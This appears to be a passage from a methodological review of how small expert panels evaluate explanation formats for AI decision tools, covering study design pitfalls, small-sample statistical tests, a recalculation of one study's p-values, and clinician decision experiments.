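Developers sometimes save time by asking colleagues what users will like. Girmay and Möhrle (2025) tested how well this works in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*. In an earlier survey, 14 dairy farmers had rated four ways of explaining why a hypothetical herd management system had flagged a cow for possible mastitis, an udder infection. The formats were a written statement, a set of rules showing whether each measurement was in the healthy range, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a chart of the cow's measurements over time. Girmay and Möhrle then asked 13 people who develop software for dairy farms to predict how farmers would rate the formats.

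The table gives median ratings out of 5. The last column shows how many developers thought each format would suit farmers best.

| Format | Understandable: farmers | Understandable: developers' guess | Trust: farmers | Trust: developers' guess | Developers' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Rules | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Herd comparison | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1 |
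| Chart over time | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3 |

The farmers liked the chart over time best and the rules second. With so few people, a gap of half a point means little, but the developers' predictions about the chart were off by 1.5 points on both measures. They expected farmers to find it harder to understand, and to trust it more, than the farmers did. Some developers chose the written statement because they thought farmers had no time for detail, but one farmer complained that it had too little detail.

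The farmers' own answers also seem to conflict, because they gave their favorite format their lowest trust rating. Girmay and Möhrle could not explain this. The farmers were rating their trust in a system that used the format, and they may like a chart of raw measurements because it lets them judge for themselves instead of trusting the system. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have rejected the format that farmers most wanted.

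### A tool with and without its explanation

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports a paired study with a less favorable result. The researchers' tool, CORONET, recommends whether to admit or discharge a cancer patient who has COVID-19. The 23 participants, who were doctors, nurses and a pharmacist, worked through ten invented patients online. For the first five, they saw the tool's recommendation and a severity score from 0 to 3 on a colored bar. For the other five, they also saw an explanation made up of a SHAP bar chart and a plot of where the patient stood among earlier patients. They answered the same questions about the tool after each set.

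Before the cases, 20 of the 23 said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation. When they got this information, their attitudes did not change significantly on any question, including those on satisfaction, trust, understanding and reassurance. Many individuals changed their ratings, but in both directions. Satisfaction rose for 34% and fell for 23%, while reassurance rose for 22% and fell for 35%. The closest result to a benefit came when clinicians were unsure what to do, where 52% found the tool more helpful with the explanation and 22% found it less helpful (p = 0.056). A study of 23 people can easily miss a modest effect, so this is weak evidence that explanations do nothing. But it shows that most professionals can call a chart easy to interpret, as 78% did here, without thinking better of the tool.

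Unlike the other panels, this one also made decisions, which the researchers recorded and timed. They designed two patient cases in which the tool would wrongly recommend discharge, because CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19 and these patients needed admission for complications of their cancer treatment. Of the 23 clinicians, 15 followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation and 11 did when it came with one. When the tool was right, nearly nine in ten decisions were correct. The ratings alone would not have shown that around half the clinicians would send home a patient who needed admission.

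The drop from 15 to 11 may have nothing to do with the explanation. The two wrong recommendations concerned different patients, everyone saw the cases in the same order, and the explanation always came second. The same problem affects the timings. When clinicians agreed with the tool, their median decision time fell from 48 seconds without the explanation to 38 with it. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk that explanations make people too quick to accept advice that suits them, but they also note that participants may have got used to the layout or lost interest. The researchers had estimated 30 minutes for the questionnaire, and the median participant finished in 16.

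### More information or a better format

The two explanations in the crypto study differed in both form and content. The baseline summarized attributes, while the other was a narrative that identified a laundering pattern and drew on expert knowledge and news that the baseline lacked. Experts may have preferred the narrative because of its form or because it told them more, and the study can't separate the two.

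To separate them, researchers can present each set of information in each form. The ratings in this example are invented.

| | Chart or diagram | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction attributes only | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Attributes plus the laundering pattern | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The four cells together show that prose adds only 0.1 points to the score, while the extra information adds 0.9. A simple diagram of the money's route, with the name of the pattern above it, would therefore have done almost as well as the prose narrative. A study that compared only the top left cell with the bottom right would find that prose narratives score a full point higher than charts, because it would not separate the two effects.

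If four versions are too many for a small panel, adding just one, the baseline's own facts written as prose, would show how much the prose contributes. Such comparisons are necessary when researchers credit the form of an explanation, as Na and colleagues do when they attribute the result to the "narrative, path-level structure" of their rationales. A company that only wants to know which of two finished products people prefer can skip them.

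Keeping the content constant is hard, especially with a language model. Khalid and colleagues instruct theirs to use only the SHAP values and measurements it receives, and to add no unsupported diagnosis. In their published example, the prediction was "anomaly", but according to the report, the main features strongly indicate a premature ventricular contraction, a specific kind of extra heartbeat. A cardiologist may find this helpful, but the SHAP chart doesn't contain it. Someone who knows the field therefore has to check each sentence for information that isn't in the chart.

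Comparisons of established methods have the same weakness. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. All 15 saw three explanations of one patient's risk. One was a SHAP chart. Another was a table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to the patient's lab values that would have changed the prediction. The third was an Anchors rule, which lists the conditions that had to hold for the prediction. Twelve participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last. Many praised the SHAP chart's bars and colors, which suggests that the form mattered. But participants also judged the content. One cardiologist liked the number of factors the SHAP chart covered, and ten participants found the Anchors rule incomplete.

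### Who builds the baseline

In most of these studies, the people who invented the new format also prepared the baseline it was compared with. This can skew the comparison even if nobody cheats, because they may have spent much more time on their own format, and they believe in advance that the other is inadequate. Na and colleagues argue that SHAP cannot represent the sequence of steps in money laundering, and they write that their panel confirms this. But they describe the baseline as a summary of transaction attributes and do not say that it included SHAP values, so the panel may never have seen any.

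The dairy study suggests that developers can choose a weak baseline by accident, since they don't know which alternatives users would value. The fairest baseline is often the screen that professionals use now, because a new format has to replace it. If no such screen exists, researchers can ask someone outside the team to make the best possible version of the rival format, with the same time and access to users. They should also publish both explanations in full so that readers can judge the comparison.

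Wysocki and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using their tool's ordinary recommendation and score as the baseline, so they didn't have to build a competing format that might have been weak. They had good reason to hope that the explanation would do well, because they had helped design the tool's output and had worked on the layout of the SHAP chart with oncologists and interface designers. Haas and colleagues had two senior cardiologists, neither of whom had worked on the model or the prototype, review the patient case and all three explanations before the interviews. Such a review can catch a clumsy or misleading baseline, but it cannot make two formats equally polished.

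### Guessing which format is new

Study participants often guess what the researchers hope to find and unintentionally help them find it, which psychologists call a demand effect. A professional who sees a bare list of attributes next to a fluent rationale can guess which one the researchers built. Politeness alone might raise the rationale's rating by half a point, and by more if the researcher is a colleague or is in the room. In the heart failure interviews, one of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype.

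None of these studies measured demand effects, so their size is unknown. The CORONET study is some evidence that they don't always determine the result. Participants saw the explanation halfway through, just before answering the same questions again, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were testing. If they had simply wanted to please the researchers, their ratings should have risen.

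Researchers can make the new format harder to identify. They can give both formats neutral names and the same fonts and page design, have someone outside the project run the sessions, and collect answers anonymously, as Girmay and Möhrle did. They can also tell participants, truthfully, that they will use whichever format works better. Comparing established methods helps too, because the researchers have no invention of their own to defend. For example, Haas and colleagues helped build the prototype, but not SHAP, counterfactuals or Anchors.

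The wording of an item can also reveal which answer the researchers hope for. "The report increases trust" encourages people to agree. A neutral version would be "How did the report affect your trust?", with answers for the cardiologist to choose from, ranging from "lowered it a lot" to "raised it a lot".

At the end of a session, researchers can ask participants which format they thought was the researchers' own. If only those who identified the new format preferred it, a likely reason is that they were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The check is imperfect because participants may assume that the format they liked was the new one.

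### Liking the prose

Language models wrote both the crypto rationales and the heartbeat reports. These models can write smooth, confident paragraphs about almost anything, and readers may take the ease of reading as a sign that the reasoning is sound. This problem is separate from that of extra content, because a paragraph can seem more convincing than a chart even when it adds no information.

A written explanation can also be good without describing the model's reasoning. Na and colleagues choose the chain of labels for a rationale by how closely it matches the transaction and the news, and their formula has no term for the model's score. The rationale could therefore describe a suspicious transaction very well without showing why the model flagged it. Experts on a panel see only the text, so they cannot tell whether it reflects the model's reasoning.

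To find out whether experts respond to the substance of an explanation, researchers need to include some fluent explanations that deserve low ratings. Na and colleagues used two scenarios, both real anomalies. They could have added an innocent transfer that the system had flagged by mistake, with an equally polished rationale. If the experts had trusted that rationale as much as the others, the trust scale would have been measuring style. Khalid and colleagues could likewise have included reports that cited the wrong features of a heartbeat. Some researchers go further and use explanations with no real content as controls. Cases like these take little work to prepare, and a panel of twelve can rate two or three of them.

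### What small panels find

Small panels are good at finding faults in an explanation, because one competent person who is confused by a label is enough to show that it is confusing. Showing that professionals in general prefer one format requires a representative sample. If a chart would mislead 30% of clinicians, the chance that it misleads at least one member of a panel of five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and with twelve members it is almost 99%. In the heart failure interviews, no substantially new themes appeared after the thirteenth participant.

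The diabetes panel's comments are more useful than its average ratings. Two of the five clinicians needed help to understand the SHAP summary plot, which shows one colored dot per patient for each feature. An endocrinologist warned that colleagues without training in data science might read a large SHAP value as a large clinical effect. A doctor who made this mistake could expect too much from treating the factor with that value.

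Haas and colleagues found similar problems even though they had briefly explained each format first. Several participants did not understand the axis labels or units of the SHAP chart, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Participants also asked for the normal range of each lab value, which doctors are used to seeing on a lab report. Some read the counterfactuals as steps to take one after another, when each row of the table was a separate alternative. This misreading could be dangerous in a tool that gives advice on patients, and a better table heading might prevent it.

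Participants in more than one panel wanted to see change over time. Two of the diabetes clinicians asked for blood sugar over several visits instead of a single measurement. One of the cardiologists said that how a value changed often mattered more than the value itself. Another said they would call a patient whose risk had risen tenfold, but learned little from a risk of 83% alone. The farmers chose the chart that showed change over time for much the same reason. SHAP can only divide the score among the inputs that the model receives, so if these include just the latest measurement, redesigning the SHAP chart cannot add the history. The developers would have to show past values next to the explanation or retrain the model to use them.

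## Statistics for a small panel

Suppose twelve experts each rate a SHAP chart and a written account of the same alert for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Two of them rate the account 2 points higher than the chart, five rate it 1 point higher, four rate both the same, and one rates the chart 1 point higher. On average, the account scores 0.67 points higher. Another twelve experts would have given a different average, so the researchers need to know how easily chance alone could produce a difference of 0.67.

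Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if experts in general have no preference. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below .05. A two-sided p-value counts extreme results in favor of either format.

### Three tests of the same ratings

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, which is how much the mean would typically vary from one panel to the next:

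t = mean difference / (SD of differences / √n)

The twelve differences have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.89, so the standard error is 0.26 and t is 2.60. With n − 1 = 11 degrees of freedom, p is .025. The test assumes that the experts answered independently, an assumption that fails for colleagues who discussed the cases. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, a paper on comparing search systems, explains that the mean difference has to be roughly normal, and that it gets closer to normal as the sample grows. The individual differences can never be normal with five-point ratings, and they don't have to be, although this is often stated as a requirement.

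The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the four zero differences and ranks the other eight by size, ignoring their direction. The six 1-point differences share the average of ranks 1 to 6, which is 3.5, and the two 2-point differences share 7.5. The ranks in favor of the chart add up to 3.5, against 32.5 for the account. If neither format were better, each of the eight differences could equally well have gone the other way, which makes 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns. Seven of them give the chart a rank sum of 3.5 or less. Doubling that count for a two-sided test gives p = 14/256 = .055. The test assumes that the sizes of the differences can be ranked and that, without a real effect, the differences would be symmetrical around zero.

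The sign test counts only the direction of each expert's preference. Seven of the eight experts with a preference chose the account, which gives p = 18/256 = .070. This test makes the fewest assumptions, but it treats strong and slight preferences alike. For large samples of normally distributed differences, it needs about 1.5 times as many people as the signed-rank test to achieve the same power, according to *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017).

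The same ratings are therefore significant on one test and not on the other two. The three results are about equally strong evidence, and nobody should adopt or reject a format because of the difference between p = .025 and p = .055. But researchers who try all three tests and report the one with the lowest p-value will get too many false positives, so they should choose a test before they see the ratings.

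The p-values don't measure how large the preference is, so researchers often also report an effect size, d_z, which is the mean difference divided by the SD of the differences. It equals t/√n, so readers can calculate it from any paired t-test. In this example it is 0.75. A small preference can produce a large d_z if it is very consistent. On an averaged scale, for example, a mean difference of 0.2 points with an SD of 0.2 gives a d_z of 1. Papers should therefore also give the difference in points.

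### Ties and the smallest possible p-value

Ties are common on a five-point scale, and they shrink a small panel further. In the example, they left only eight of the twelve experts in the signed-rank test. Ties can also make the median difference useless as a summary. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation* compares patients' and physicians' satisfaction ratings on six items. The differences were highly significant on every item in the signed-rank test, but the median difference was zero each time because so many pairs gave the same rating.

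When there are ties, statistical software often replaces the exact count of patterns with a normal approximation. For the twelve experts, the approximation gives a p-value of about .04 instead of .055, so whether a paper reports a significant result can depend on a software default. Researchers with small panels should request the exact test.

The exact test has a minimum p-value. The most extreme result is that everyone with a preference favors the same format. Two of the 2ⁿ patterns are that extreme, one for each format, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/2ⁿ. This minimum is 2/64 = .031 with six experts and 2/32 = .0625 with five, so five experts can never reach .05 on the signed-rank test, even if all of them strongly prefer the account. Ties don't count toward n, so a panel of eight with three ties has the same problem. The four fraud analysts at Rabobank and the five clinicians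 in the diabetes study would have been too few for this test even if they had compared two formats.

A t-test has no such minimum. If four experts rate the account 1 point higher and a fifth rates it 2 points higher, t is 6 and p is .004. That p-value depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which five ratings are too few to check. If all five differences are exactly 1 point, the SD is zero and t is undefined. In simulations with no true mean difference but a skewed distribution, Urbano found that the t-test gave a false positive in 8.4% of samples of five, instead of the intended 5%.

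### What a panel can detect

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The table shows the smallest true d_z that a two-sided paired t-test detects with 80% power.

| Experts | Smallest d_z detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.6 |
| 34 | 0.5 |

If the differences have an SD of 1 point, these figures are also in rating points. A panel of twelve would then detect a true advantage of 0.9 points four times in five, but one of 0.5 points only about one time in three.

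Low power also distorts significant results. With twelve experts, p falls below .05 only if the observed d_z is at least 0.64. If the true value is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will show more than twice the true effect. A field that publishes mainly significant results from small panels will therefore overestimate how much experts like new formats.

### Whether ratings are numbers

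Subtracting one rating from another treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the labels 1 to 5 could be replaced by A to E without losing information, and nobody would subtract B from D. On this view, ratings are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them.

Many researchers choose the signed-rank test to avoid this problem, but the test subtracts the ratings before it ranks the differences. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* gives the example of a pain scale, where the test has to treat the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Of the three tests, only the sign test uses order alone. Researchers appear divided between the other two. In 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 61 uses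 of the signed-rank test and 54 of the paired t-test on ordinal data.

Part of the dispute is about whether researchers subtract scores on single items or averages of several items. The University of Virginia Library's *Nonparametric and Parametric Power* describes an exchange of four papers in a medical education journal that ended by distinguishing the two. Averages take many more values and behave more like measurements. Syiem and Velloso report wide agreement that single items are unsuitable for methods that need equal distances between response options, but continuing disagreement about averaged scales.

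Researchers can use simulations to check how much the violation matters, because they know whether the simulated data contain an effect. Derrick and White (2017), in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, generated pairs of correlated opinions, converted each opinion to one of five ratings, and ran each test 10,000 times per setting. The table shows some of their results for samples of ten with a correlation of 0.75. Pratt's test is a version of the signed-rank test that ranks the zero differences along with the others, then drops them.

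| Test | False positives when the formats are equal | Real 1-point shift in the median detected |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.4% | 39.7% |
| Signed-rank test | 2.4% | 30.3% |
| Pratt's test | 5.5% | 41.9% |

The ordinary signed-rank test does worst because it discards the ties. With samples of 20, all three tests detected the shift between 71% and 75% of the time. *Comparison of the t vs. Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Test for Likert Scale Data* (Meek, Ozgur and Dunning, 2007) reached a similar conclusion from 27,850 simulated samples, although it compared ratings with a fixed value rather than in pairs. With ten ratings on a five-point scale and a true difference of 1 point, the t-test missed the difference in about 18% of samples and the signed-rank test in about 31%.

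Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, found much more serious errors, including false positives, missed effects and means in the wrong order. The two sides reach different conclusions partly because they simulate different situations. Derrick and White gave both sets of opinions the same spread, so equal formats always produced the same distribution of ratings. In practice, experts may disagree more about one format than another.

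Suppose experts' underlying opinions of the chart and the written account both average 4.5, with an SD of 0.5 for the chart and 2 for the account. Each expert rounds their opinion to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. The chart's ratings will average about 4.5 and the account's only about 4.0, because experts who love the account cannot rate it above 5, while those who dislike it can go as low as 1. With enough experts, a t-test will indicate that they prefer the chart, even though the average opinions are equal. A developer may still want to know that the account gets more low ratings.

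Skewed differences are another problem, especially for the signed-rank test, which assumes that the differences are symmetric. In Urbano's simulations of skewed differences with a true mean of zero, the signed-rank test gave false positives in 11.7% of samples of 50 and 62.9% of samples of 500, while the t-test stayed between 5% and 6%. This does little harm in a panel of a dozen but would do more in a larger study.

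These results favor the t-test when a small panel rates both formats near the middle of an averaged scale, with Pratt's test as a reasonable check. A test of averages is not enough when ratings pile up at 5 or a format splits the panel. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which Marines are more likely than students to report never being sad, and also more likely to report always being sad. The averages suggest that students are sadder, which hides the larger share of Marines who report always being sad. A panel of twelve can avoid this problem by publishing all 24 ratings in a small table.

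### Ordinal mixed models

Ordinal regression uses the order of ratings without assuming that the steps between them are equal. As Schnuerch and colleagues describe it, the model treats each rating as the visible result of a hidden, continuous opinion. Four thresholds divide the hidden scale into five regions, one for each rating. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the regions can have different widths. A better format shifts opinions upwards, which moves some of them across a threshold.

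For example, suppose opinions of the chart follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and the thresholds are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. About 31% of experts will rate the chart 4 or 5. If the written account shifts opinions up by 0.5, the share who give a 4 or 5 rises to 50%, and the share who give a 5 rises from 7% to 16%. Such percentages are often easier to interpret than a mean difference.

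A mixed model adds terms for the people and cases in the study. One version is:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(threshold k − format effect − expert − case)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the hidden scale into a probability. The expert term accounts for strict and lenient raters, and the case term accounts for alerts on which every explanation gets high ratings. Researchers should also let the format effect differ between experts and between cases. Otherwise, the estimate of the average effect will appear more precise than it is.

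*Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) is a tutorial that uses free software. Syiem and Velloso provide worked examples of ordinal mixed models. The 94 conference papers contained only eight analyses that used such models.

The usual ordinal model assumes that a format shifts opinions without changing their spread. Researchers who use it would make the same mistake as with the t-test about the account that divides the panel, unless they also let the spread differ between formats. Twelve experts who rate two formats once provide only 24 ratings, too few for stable estimates of four thresholds, a format effect and the variation between experts. Ordinal models are most useful when each expert rates many cases.

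### Several cases from one expert

If twelve experts rate both formats on ten cases, the researchers have 120 differences. They cannot treat these as 120 independent observations, because an expert who dislikes long texts will probably mark the written account down every time. How much the extra ratings are worth depends on ρ, the correlation between two differences from the same expert. With m cases per expert, the number of independent observations is in effect:

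(experts × m) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 120 differences carry only as much information as about 22 independent ones. A t-test that treats all 120 as independent will use a standard error less than half as large as it should be, and will produce false positives too often. The simplest remedy is to average each expert's ten differences and test the twelve averages.

Averaging solves the problem for experts, but the cases are also a sample, so a result may not hold for other cases. For example, a written account may help with a complicated chain of transfers but not with a single large payment. Researchers who compare search systems have long accepted that their search topics are a sample from a larger population, and the tests that Urbano discusses assess whether a result would hold for other topics. Researchers who study explanations usually treat only the people as a sample.

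The squared standard error of the average format effect has three parts:

(variance between cases / cases) + (variance between experts / experts) + (remaining variance / (experts × cases))

Adding experts reduces the second and third parts but not the first. Suppose the format effect has a variance of 0.25 between cases, so it typically differs from the average by half a point. With two cases, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.25/2), or about 0.35 points, however many experts take part. The table also assumes a variance of 0.25 between experts and a remaining variance of 0.5.

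| Experts | Standard error with 2 cases | With 10 cases | With 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Twelve experts with ten cases give a more precise answer than 1,000 experts with two. This helps researchers who struggle to recruit specialists, since an extra case takes a few minutes of each expert's time.

With only two cases, researchers cannot reliably estimate the variance between cases. A 95% confidence interval that allowed for this variance would have one degree of freedom and extend 12.7 standard errors in each direction. With a standard error of 0.35 points, that is about 4.5 points, more than the largest possible difference on a five-point scale. Researchers can still draw conclusions about the two cases, but they have no statistical basis for extending those conclusions to alerts in general.

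### Three or more formats and many questions

To compare three or more formats, researchers often use the Friedman test. The test converts each expert's ratings to ranks and checks whether the formats' rank totals differ more than chance would explain. If twelve experts rank three formats from 1 (best) to 3 and no format is better, each format should total about 24. Totals of 17, 24 and 31 give a test statistic of 8.2 and a p-value of about .017. Because the test uses only the order of each person's ratings, it does not assume that the steps on the rating scale are equal. With two formats, it is equivalent to the sign test.

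A significant Friedman test shows only that the formats are not all equal. To find out which ones differ, researchers have to compare them in pairs. Three formats make three pairs, and four make six. Asking about several qualities, such as trust and clarity, multiplies the number of tests. If twelve tests were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. One person's ratings usually rise and fall together, so the true chance is lower but still well above 5%.

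The Holm correction keeps the overall chance of any false positive at 5% or less. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With twelve tests, they compare the smallest with .05/12, the next with .05/11, and so on up to .05/1. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and treat it and all later ones as not significant. The correction makes the exact tests even more demanding, because the smallest of twelve p-values has to be below .0042, which takes at least nine experts who all favor the same format.

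### Recalculating the crypto study

Na and colleagues report twelve paired t-tests, for six kinds of rating in each of two cases, all with p < .001. The last three columns of the table were calculated for this report, assuming two-sided tests and 23 degrees of freedom, because 24 experts took part. The published t-values are negative, but the table omits the sign.

| Case | Rating | t | Published p | Two-sided p | p after Holm correction | d_z |
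|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust | 2.346 | < .004 | .028 | .07 | 0.48 |
| 1 | Usefulness | 3.342 | < .001 | .003 | .02 | 0.68 |
| 1 | Ease of use | 3.974 | < .001 | .0006 | < .01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | Consistency | 5.003 | < .001 | < .0001 | < .01 | 1.02 |
| 1 | Explainability | 6.859 | < .001 | < .0001 | < .01 | 1.40 |
| 1 | Clarity | 2.421 | < .012 | .024 | .07 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Trust | 2.298 | < .001 | .031 | .07 | 0.47 |
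| 2 | Usefulness | 4.243 | < .001 | .0003 | < .01 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Ease of use | 3.015 | < .021 | .006 | .02 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Consistency | 4.463 | < .001 | .0002 | < .01 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Explainability | 5.972 | < .001 | < .0001 | < .01 | 1.22 |
| 2 | Clarity | 3.194 | < .003 | .004 | .02 | 0.65 |

Only six of the twelve t-values give a p-value below .001. Even the published table is inconsistent with the text, since four of its entries have limits above .001. The largest discrepancy is for trust in the second case, where a t of 2.298 gives a p-value of about .03. The assumed degrees of freedom cannot explain this discrepancy, because the same t would give a p-value of .02 even with an infinitely large panel.

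The errors affect the paper's main claims. Its abstract highlights significant improvements in trustworthiness, perceived usefulness and clarity, with p < .001. Of the six tests of these qualities, only the one for usefulness in the second case has a p-value below .001.

After the Holm correction, both trust results and the clarity result for the first case are no longer significant, but they are borderline. If the researchers had corrected for the six tests in each case separately, all twelve results would remain significant, one or two of them barely. All twelve also remain significant if the researchers used one-sided tests, which halve the p-values, but the paper does not mention this, and only six values would be below .001 even then.

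The results for explainability and consistency are strong under any of these choices. The experts clearly thought that the written rationale explained more. The evidence that they trusted it more is much weaker. A d_z of 0.47 from 24 people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.9, so the true effect on trust could be negligible or large. Without means or SDs, we can't convert the effect into rating points. It would be about a quarter of a point if the SD of the differences were 0.5, and about half a point if it were 1.

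### When a study finds no difference

A confidence interval shows which true values are reasonably compatible with the data. For the twelve experts at the start of this section, the 95% interval for the account's advantage runs from 0.10 to 1.23 points. This is more informative than the p-value of .025 because it shows that the advantage might be too small to matter or larger than one point.

Intervals are even more useful when a result is not significant. Suppose another panel of twelve gives the account an average advantage of 0.2 points, with an SD of 0.9. The p-value is well above .05, but the researchers can't conclude from this that the formats are equally good. The interval runs from −0.37 to 0.77, so the account could easily be better by half a point or more.

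*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of showing people what an AI agent had done. It reports "no meaningful effect" on accuracy among twelve participants, based on a standardized difference of 0.18. If this is d_z, the mean paired difference divided by its standard deviation, its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.75, so the new display could have made people somewhat less accurate or considerably more accurate. The CORONET study, with 23 clinicians, had 80% power only to detect a d_z of about 0.6 or more.

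To show that two formats are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 0.3 points. In the usual test, they then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. With twelve experts and an SD of 0.9, the interval extends 0.47 points on either side of the mean, so the panel could not show equivalence even if its average difference were zero. The researchers would need nearly 80 experts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the formats are equal.

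### Choosing a method for very small groups

Few studies have anywhere near 80 experts. In the healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, purely quantitative studies had between 3 and 223 participants. Of the 21 with 16 or fewer participants, only six listed the sample size as a limitation. Qualitative studies, which rely on interviews and observation, had between 2 and 21 participants.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider samples of 16 or fewer people too small for a quantitative study to support meaningful conclusions. They advise researchers who expect few participants to do a thorough qualitative study instead, which they consider more informative than statistics from such a small sample.

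The advice is sound for most comparisons of formats, but the judgment on small samples is too broad. Seven experts would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one on explainability in the first crypto case (d_z = 1.40), while detecting an effect as small as the one on trust in that study would take nearly 40. Researchers who can recruit only eight specialists and expect a modest difference will learn more by asking them to think aloud over ten varied cases than by testing their average ratings of two cases.

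## Experiments in which clinicians rate explanations and make decisions

Some researchers ask a panel of experts to rate each explanation and to make decisions with it. They can then check whether a format that experts like also changes their decisions, and whether those decisions improve.

### Accepting the advice

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery used three versions of a decision support system. One showed only the system's result, another added SHAP values, and the third added a clinical explanation to the SHAP values. With each version, the clinicians worked through six written cases and made a decision on each before and after seeing the output. The researchers counterbalanced the versions.

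They measured acceptance with a score called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A score of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The clinicians also filled in Hoffman and colleagues' trust and satisfaction scales, each with a maximum score of 40, and the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The first three rows of the table combine the study's separate averages for faculty, fellows and residents.

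| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Satisfaction | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Usability | 60 | 69 | 73 |

Every score rose with each addition. Satisfaction rose the most, but some of that rise was inevitable because the satisfaction scale is about explanations and the first version didn't have one. The usability ratings also seem to partly reflect general approval. Clinicians rated the system easier to use as it showed them more (3.60, 3.94 and 4.17 out of 5), but their ratings of its unnecessary complexity stayed at just under 2.

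Among clinicians from surgical departments, average satisfaction rose from 18 to 31 and trust from 25 to 31, both highly significant increases. Their weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not significant (p = .67). Among clinicians from emergency departments, weight of advice nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. These groups are small, so the contrast may be due to chance, but the surgical group's results show that professionals can approve of an explanation much more than they act on it.

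Even a large rise in acceptance would not show that decisions had improved. Suppose a clinician plans to order 2 units of blood, the system recommends 6, and the clinician changes the order to 5. The weight of advice is 0.75. The change improves the order if the patient needs 6 units, but makes it worse if the patient needs 3, because the order goes from 1 unit too low to 2 too high. The score is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't include the amount the patient needs. The study's outcomes were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, so it can't show which case was more common.

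As in the crypto study, the version that did best also gave more information, so its form may have made no difference. The result is still useful to a developer who plans to show SHAP values alone, because the same people accepted the advice more readily when the values came with an interpretation.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that acceptance of the AI's advice depends on the type of explanation. Average agreement with the AI was 0.76 when it showed examples and 0.63 when it showed each feature's contribution, compared with 0.42 for a traditional scoring rule without AI.

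### When nearly every diagnosis is right

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, checked doctors' decisions against correct answers. They gave 22 general practitioners 40 simulated cases of lung disease, in which conditions such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation can look alike. For each case, the doctors had up to 90 seconds to read about the patient. They then saw an AI's diagnosis, opened its explanation, and chose one of three diagnoses.

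Chu and colleagues varied both the format of the AI's explanation (a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or a text with highlighted key words) and how often the AI gave wrong suggestions, which was set at two levels. Every doctor worked through all eight combinations in counterbalanced order, with five cases in each, and rated trust and mental effort (on the NASA-TLX) after each combination. Unlike many studies, this one compared forms of explanation rather than amounts of information, because all four formats presented the same diagnostic evidence.

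The number of errors in the table follows from the published accuracy and the 220 decisions made with each format.

| | Decision tree | Flowchart | Table | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 95.5% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Errors | 6 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Seconds per case, reliable AI | 79 | 99 | 85 | 87 |
| Seconds per case, unreliable AI | 107 | 113 | 91 | 96 |
| Mental effort | 6.87 | 8.35 | 7.34 | 7.92 |
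| Trust (out of 5) | 4.05 | 3.53 | 3.02 | 4.17 |
| Doctors who preferred it | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

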